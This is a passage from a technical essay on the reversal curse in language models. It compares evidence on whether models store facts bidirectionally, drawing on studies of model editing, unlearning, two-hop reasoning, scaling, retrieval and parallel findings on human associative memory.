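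A bilinear structure can be read in either direction because *s*ᵀ*Mo* = *o*ᵀ*M*ᵀ*s*, so if *M* represents "husband", its transpose should represent "wife". Kim and colleagues confirmed that the transposed "husband" matrix identified wives with high accuracy in the successful model. These matrices are the researchers' descriptions of the model's states, so they don't prove that the network itself transposes anything. But fine-tuning the successful model to change one "husband" fact usually changed the reverse "wife" fact too, which almost never happened in the failed model. This is good evidence that the two directions share weights in the successful model.

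The family data strongly favour such sharing, however. A model that stores each person's place in the family tree can work out all 36 facts, which takes far less storage than 36 separate links. For an isolated pair, such as a director and a film, sharing could at most halve the storage. The task is also easier than finding one name in a million, because relatives share a family name and the question gives it, so the model only has to choose among ten first names. Kim and colleagues leave open whether large pretrained models contain the same structure, and think it unlikely that all knowledge takes a single form.

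In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) used arbitrary pairs instead. They represented each entity with a single vector, so the models never had to read or write a name. They trained the models on both directions of the facts about one set of entities, but on only one randomly chosen direction of each fact about another set. On the missing directions, ordinary transformers reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first in the model's ranking and 0.5 if it always comes second.

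Zhu and colleagues found that reversal failed completely with single-token entities, but they had only 140 pairs in both orders. Wang and Sun's smallest experiment had 2,500 entities and six pairs of relations to learn the rule from, and they trained for three million steps. They also report each model's best score on the test facts at any point in training, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on fresh facts. Even so, next-token prediction with an ordinary transformer evidently doesn't rule out learning to reverse arbitrary facts.

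The ability disappeared when Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and let ten entities share each token. Reverse accuracy was 0.0% in every version of the standard transformer they tried.

They attribute this to a failure to bind together what the model learns about one entity, and suggest two causes. One is that the model represents Cruise differently when it reads his name, in the lower layers, and when it is about to write it, in the upper layers. What it learns about Cruise as a cue then doesn't affect Cruise as an answer. The other is interference between similar names. If α and β are the hidden activations that two names produce, and *g*ₐ and *g*_b are the gradients for their representations *a* and *b*, a training step of size η changes *a* by approximately

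−η‖α‖²*g*ₐ − η(α·β)*g*_b.

The second term comes from the other person, and grows with the overlap between the two names' activations.

To address the first cause, Wang and Sun built a model, based on an approach called JEPA, that predicts the next entity's internal representation instead of the tokens of its name. The same representation therefore serves as both cue and answer. This produced substantial reverse recall, but accuracy fell as they added layers or let more entities share a name. A special memory layer that gives each name its own slot improved accuracy considerably. A wider ordinary network with about the same number of parameters improved it only slightly, so the benefit didn't come from extra capacity. The memory layer didn't help a standard transformer that still predicted tokens.

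Wang and Sun argue that reverse training and similar remedies "side-step" the problem because the model still stores the two directions separately. Golovneva and colleagues' birth-date result supports this. But Wang and Sun's design works only because they know where in the network each entity's representation forms and that each name belongs to exactly one entity. Real text refers to the same woman as both "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Tom Cruise's mother", and separate slots for the two phrases would make it harder to combine facts about her.

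Transformers can store a fact in a form that works in both directions, at least in small models with suitable data. The remedies that have worked on ordinary names explicitly train the reverse direction, and those results are at least as consistent with the model storing two separate links, one for each direction, as with it storing a single record.

### The same dispute about human memory

Psychologists have argued over a similar question for decades. In a typical experiment, people study pairs of unrelated words and then try to recall one word when given the other. On the independent-associations view, learning the pair A–B creates one link from A to B and another from B to A, each with its own strength. On the associative-symmetry view, which Köhler proposed in 1947 and Asch and Ebenholtz developed in 1962, people learn the pair as a single unit.

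On average, people recall such pairs about equally well in both directions, but this doesn't show that they store each pair only once, because two separate links could be equally strong. Unequal averages wouldn't show that they store it twice, since a single record could still give a lower score in one direction if one of the words were harder to produce. Kahana (2002), in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, argued that researchers should instead test the same pair in both directions and see whether success in one predicts success in the other.

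Suppose someone studies 100 pairs and recalls 60 in each direction:

| | Recalled both ways | Forward only | Backward only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record per pair | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Two independent links | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |

People sometimes fail a question they answered correctly a few minutes earlier, so real memory is less consistent than in the first row. The correlation between forward and backward recall should therefore be compared with the correlation between two tests in the same direction. According to Caplan and colleagues (2006), the first is nearly as high as the second.

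This favours a single record for word pairs, but separate links could also produce a correlation. Aenugu and Huber point out that people with better memories tend to do well on both tests, and that easy pairs are easy in both directions. Accidental practice in the backward direction, which many experiments give people, may also be a confound. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training and stimulus overlap*, removed that practice, separated the paired items in time, and still found robust symmetry.

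The symmetry doesn't extend to everything people remember. *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists* (Kahana and Caplan, 2002) found that forward recall was better than backward recall for groups of three words and for longer lists. The Psychonomic Society's *Why we don't serve "cheese and macaroni"* describes later experiments on words that are already related in meaning. For these, people seem to hold a separate connection in each direction and can strengthen one more than the other. Human memory may therefore use both forms of storage, depending on the material.

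We can apply a rough version of Kahana's test to GPT-5 with the figures in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on forward questions, 74% on reverse questions and about 65% on both. If the two directions were independent, it would have recalled 0.829 × 0.74, or 61%, on both. If it had recalled every reverse fact in the forward direction too, it would have recalled 74% on both. The actual 65% is closer to the 61% expected under independence. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 between the two directions, and the highest correlation possible with these scores is about 0.77.

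That correlation is weak if GPT-5 stores each fact once, especially since well-known facts should be easier in both directions and so raise it. But some names are harder to produce than others, and changes in wording add noise. Both would lower the correlation even if each fact were stored once. Psychologists compare this kind of correlation with how well success on one forward question predicts success on another forward question about the same fact, but that comparison is missing here.

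## What does each reading imply for changing, combining and measuring what a model knows?

If a model holds a fact as one record, correcting its answer to "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" would also correct its answer about her son. If it holds the fact as two links, the second answer would stay wrong until someone corrected it separately.

### Changing a fact in one direction

Model editing changes a few of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer, without retraining. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where to edit. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the vectors for each subject's name, which made the right answer less probable. They then restored the original internal states one at a time. The most effective states in the first part of the network were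 in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. Restoring one of them recovered nearly half of the lost probability on average.

Their editing method, ROME, changes one feed-forward layer at that point. It treats the layer's second matrix *W* as a memory that links keys to values. The key *k*\* represents the subject's name, and the researchers choose a value *v*\* that makes the model give the new answer. The new matrix is

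*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ,

where *C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and Λ is the difference *v*\* − *Wk*\*, scaled so that *Ŵk*\* = *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the layer's output changes by Λ × (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)·*k*, so the edit has little effect on a question whose key doesn't overlap with the subject's.

ROME works well on questions that start from the subject. Across 7,500 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 100% of the time, and 96.4% of the time when the researchers reworded the statement. But Meng and colleagues note that each edit works in only one direction, so changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse takes two edits.

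*Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2023) measured whether editing a fact in one direction also changes the model's answer to the reversed question. For example, they edited a model to complete "Paris is the capital of" with England instead of France, then asked it for the capital of England. The edit passed the reverse test if the model gave Paris a higher probability than London. Edits made to Llama-2 7B with ROME passed 99.70% of the time in the edited direction and 0.26% in reverse.

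The 0.26% is weaker evidence for one-way links than it looks, because the edit never removed the fact that London is the capital of England. Even if the edit had created a two-way link between Paris and England, the model might still have answered London. The change in the probability of Paris is better evidence. On average, the log-probability of the new answer to the reverse question stayed the same or fell with every editing method tested on Llama-2.

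The edited model did better on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of England is Paris, correctly answering yes 40.78% of the time. This question names Paris, so the model could use the new forward link, as Lin and colleagues' models seem to have done on multiple-choice questions. Ma, Gu and colleagues also designed an editing method that aligns the representations of the two entities in both directions. It raised the yes-or-no score to 42.72%, but the score on open-ended reverse questions only to 0.28%.

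ROME writes a value under the subject's key, so these failures are better evidence about what the edit adds than about how training stored the original fact. But they do count against one form of the relational reading. If the network used the edited matrix *W* for one question and its transpose *W*ᵀ for the reverse, changing *W* should usually have affected the reverse answers too.

Masked diffusion models are trained to predict either entity from the other, among other things, so they might seem more likely to pass. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, tested two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on the same benchmark. Each edit started from a single sentence. For a forward edit, they hid the second entity and found a value that made the model restore it. For a reverse edit, they did the same with the first entity.

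| Edit | LLaDA, edited statement | LLaDA, reverse question | Dream, edited statement | Dream, reverse question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.4% | – | 20.3% |
| Forward only | 95.5% | 22.5% | 94.9% | 20.1% |
| Forward and reverse | 97.0% | 42.0% | 94.1% | 73.0% |
| Both, averaged over several partly hidden versions | 98.5% | 63.2% | 97.7% | 83.6% |

The forward edit did not change the models' answers to reverse questions, even though these models can use text on both sides of the words they predict. Guo and colleagues calculated how strongly each question activated the edit in LLaDA. A score of 1 means the question activated it as strongly as the key used to write it. With a forward edit alone, reverse questions scored 0.08, compared with about 0.6 for rewordings of the forward question. Adding a reverse edit raised their score to 0.56.

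Wording matters because it is part of the key LLaDA uses to look up a fact. Attention in the first layer mixes the wording of the relation into the position of whichever name is visible, and the next eight feed-forward layers use this mixture as the key. The key for a question about Cruise's mother therefore depends on the phrase "mother of" as well as his name. This may also be why LLaDA did so badly on some rewordings in He, Wei and colleagues' experiments.

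The exception is Kim and colleagues' small models, which were trained from scratch on family trees. In those models, an edit to a fact usually carried over to the reverse fact. For the large models tested so far, anyone correcting a fact has to correct it in both directions and check each one.

### Removing a fact

Unlearning means training a model to forget something, such as private details about a person. On the relational reading, erasing a fact should leave the model unable to answer either the forward question or the reverse one. On the directional reading, a model that has stopped answering the forward question may still answer the reverse one.

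Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested both directions in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. For one topic, the 1986 Challenger disaster, they wrote questions about 25 facts. One direct question is how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart, and its reverse is which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. Each question has 15 variants, and a model counts as still knowing the fact if its answer to any variant reveals it.

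They applied several unlearning methods to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 2024 model, using two training sets. One was a version of LKF, an earlier benchmark that tests forgetting only with rewordings of its training questions. The other, SUITE, was their own and contains both direct and reverse questions. Before unlearning, the model answered correctly for 92% of the facts when asked directly and 100% when asked in reverse. The table shows how much it could still answer afterwards.

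| Method | LKF version, direct | LKF version, reverse | SUITE, direct | SUITE, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 16% | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| PDU | 12% | 92% | 12% | 24% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 8% | 96% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| JensUn | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

With the LKF training set, NPO, PDU and RMU removed most direct answers but almost no reverse ones. NPO's reverse score fell from 92% to zero with SUITE. The two training sets differ in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole change to the reverse questions, but the result is what we would expect if each direction needed its own training.

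GradDiff and JensUn removed most reverse answers even with the LKF version. This may not be evidence for a shared record, because both methods also removed a lot of other knowledge. The original model correctly answered 44% of questions about the shuttle that had nothing to do with the disaster, such as the year of its first flight, but after either method it answered none of them correctly. GradDiff also cut general knowledge from 86% to 64%. These methods may have taught the model to avoid the whole topic, including the shuttle's name, which is the answer to the reverse questions.

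The reverse questions were also easier to guess. Only two space shuttles have broken apart in flight, so a model could answer "Challenger" without remembering the 73 seconds. A high reverse score after unlearning therefore doesn't prove that the particular fact survived. The 25 facts would make a better test if each reverse question had a different answer.

Indirect questions can also get around unlearning. Peleg and colleagues asked, for example, how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred, which has the same answer as the direct question but leaves out the shuttle's name. After RMU, which pushes the model's internal states in a random direction when it reads about the topic, adding these questions raised the share of facts that the model still revealed from 4% to 80%. RMU had apparently blocked the cue but left the answer in place. For NPO, the share rose only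 from 16% to 28%, far below its reverse score of 92%, so the direction of the question seems to have mattered more than the missing name.

Tests of unlearning in models that process images as well as text suggest the same conclusion. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) scores four kinds of question about a person separately, because a model that no longer recognises someone when asked one kind of question may still do so when asked another.

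A model can also rebuild a missing fact from a chain of others, as in the earlier example of guessing Aristotle's teacher from facts about the Academy. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) looks for such chains and estimates a model's confidence in each chain as its lowest confidence in any of the chain's facts. It counts a chain as broken once the model can no longer supply every fact in it. On the directional reading, anyone listing these chains would also have to record which way the model can follow each link.

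A model that no longer answers questions about a fact in any direction might still store it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) distinguishes erased knowledge from suppressed knowledge by retraining the model on as many examples as the forgotten set contains and measuring how much knowledge returns. The examples can come from the forgotten facts, from related text or from unrelated text. The same procedure could help decide between the two readings. One could retrain a model on half of the forgotten facts in the forward direction only, then ask reverse questions about the other half. If those answers returned, unlearning had suppressed the reverse links without erasing them.

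### Joining two facts

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on two facts from separate documents: Ann works in Sales, and Sales is on the fourth floor. Can the model identify the floor Ann works on without first writing down her department?

On the relational reading, both facts connect to the same entity, Sales, so combining them should be fairly easy. On the directional reading, the answer to the first question has to become the cue for the second. If the model writes "Sales", the word becomes part of its input and can serve as that cue. Otherwise, the model has to turn the answer into a cue internally.

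*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B Instruct, on invented facts. The models learned the individual facts perfectly. They answered new two-step questions well when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Throughout training, the loss on the right answers stayed around the level for randomly chosen ones, so there was no sign of a weak connection that more training might have strengthened.

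A missing reverse link can't explain this failure, since the models could answer both steps separately. The failure does count against a strong form of the relational reading, in which learning two facts about the same entity automatically connects them. But a model could hold two-way records and still fail because too few layers remain for a second lookup after the first. In Meng and colleagues' account of GPT-2 XL, the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes its name, and attention in the upper layers then copies the result to the end of the question. By the time "Sales" arrives there, it is already past the layers that could look up its floor. This explanation is an inference from their account, and nobody tested it on the four fine-tuned models.

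Models can sometimes combine facts without writing out the steps. Ma, Gu and colleagues compare their reverse scores with earlier results for GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters. The earlier results include some on two-step questions, which join an edited fact to one the model already knew. After an edit that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in London, such a question might ask which country the tower is in.

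| Editing method | Two-step questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 46.5% | 2.8% |
| MEMIT, a later method for many edits at once | 47.5% | 0.2% |

The two columns come from different datasets with different scoring, so the exact gap between them isn't very meaningful. But GPT-J followed an edited fact forwards to another fact far more often than it followed one backwards. One of the two facts being combined came from pretraining, where the model had probably seen it many times and in many contexts, whereas both facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* were new. ROME also inserts the new answer partway through the network, so the later layers can still use it.

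In practice, the company with the floor plan can remedy this by letting the model write out the intermediate step, or by including some documents that state both facts together.

### What a test score counts

If models held two-way records, the direction of a test's questions wouldn't matter much. With one-way links, each question tests one link, so a score for "facts known" depends on which direction the questions run.

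In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, GPT-5's recall rate without reasoning was about 65% if a fact counts only when the model can recall it in both directions, but about 92%, by subtraction, if either direction is enough.

Many tests ask about a fact in only one direction. Most questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* start from a name, so two models could get the same score even if only one of them could work back from the attribute to the name. The scores therefore measure recall from a name, not everything a model knows about a fact, though this doesn't undermine the paper's comparison of model sizes.

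Writing reverse questions for a test takes more than swapping the names. Jeon and colleagues note that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B", and a test that assumes it is may reward a model for reversing statements it shouldn't. Even a valid inverse can have many answers. If the question is what Kafka wrote and the expected answer is *The Trial*, a model that answers *The Castle* is also correct, so the mismatch doesn't show a failure of memory.

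Ma, Gu and colleagues deal with this by sorting relations according to how many answers they have in each direction. They ask open reverse questions only where there is a single answer, and yes-or-no questions for the rest. But a yes-or-no question names both entities, so a model can answer it by checking the forward link. For relations like Kafka's, it is better to add details until only one answer fits, such as asking which Kafka novel begins with the arrest of Josef K. The added details are also cues, so the test should include the same question without Kafka's name to see how much they contribute.

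### What more parameters would change

Larger models should recall more rare facts on either reading. The forecasts for reverse questions differ, and we can roughly estimate the difference from Gu and colleagues' experiments on mixed text. They found that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/*M*^1.152, where *M* is the model's size.

On the relational reading, a model should become able to answer both directions at about the same size. On the directional reading, each order has to pass the threshold separately. If the text states a fact in reverse order ρ times as often as in forward order, learning the reverse link takes a model larger by a factor of

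(1/ρ)^(1/1.152).

| Reverse-order statements per 100 forward ones | Size needed for the reverse link, relative to the forward link |
|---|---|
| 100 | The same |
| 50 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 7 times |
| 1 | 54 times |
| 0 | No size is enough |

These factors assume that the mix of training text stays the same and that a relationship measured on invented biographies holds for much larger models and ordinary facts, which is far from certain. But they illustrate why better reverse scores in larger models wouldn't refute the directional reading. A larger model can learn from rarer sentences, including the few that put the second entity first, so its reverse score can rise even if it never learns to reverse a fact. If larger models began to answer reverse questions about the facts in the last row, which their training text never stated in that order and which they couldn't work out from other facts,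 that would be strong evidence against the directional reading.

The evidence so far suggests that changing the training text or the training method closes the gap between forward and reverse accuracy more reliably than adding parameters. In controlled experiments with artificial facts, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders made the two nearly identical. It also concluded that the models had learned what an inverse relation means and failed because of the order of the training text.

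*Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) points out that rewording "A is B" doesn't train a model to predict A from B if A still comes first. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared training methods and also found that models need training in the reverse direction.

Forecasts that extrapolate today's scores to larger models should therefore treat the two kinds of failure separately. Parameter count is a reasonable basis for predicting recall of rare facts. Predicting reverse recall also requires knowing how often the training text states facts in each order and whether developers plan to add reversed text or masked training.

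### When the model can look things up

Much of this matters less when a model can search documents. A page that says "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" contains both names, so a keyword search for either one can find it. Berglund and colleagues found that models can usually answer in either direction once the fact is in the prompt. Rarity also matters less, because one page stating the fact is enough. Correcting that page corrects both answers, if the model relies on it instead of its memory.

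Search works less well when a question needs two documents at once. Guo and colleagues built a collection of 5,528 short factual cards and compared ways of finding the right ones. For questions about a single entity, the standard keyword method BM25 put the right card first 92.8% of the time. When a question named two entities and asked for a different fact about each, BM25 and the other methods that searched with the whole question put both right cards in the top two at most about 3% of the time. Searching separately for each entity, using the diffusion models' internal state at its name, raised this to between 22% and 42%. A model that can run several searches could avoid the problem by looking up one entity at a time.

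The difference between the readings also matters when a question gives the model nothing useful to search for. Someone who half remembers a film and describes one scene needs a model that can identify the title from the scene, or at least suggest a few titles to look up. Search also doesn't help remove knowledge from a model, because deleting a page from a search index leaves the weights unchanged. A model that learned the page's contents in training may still reveal them, possibly in answer to a reversed question.
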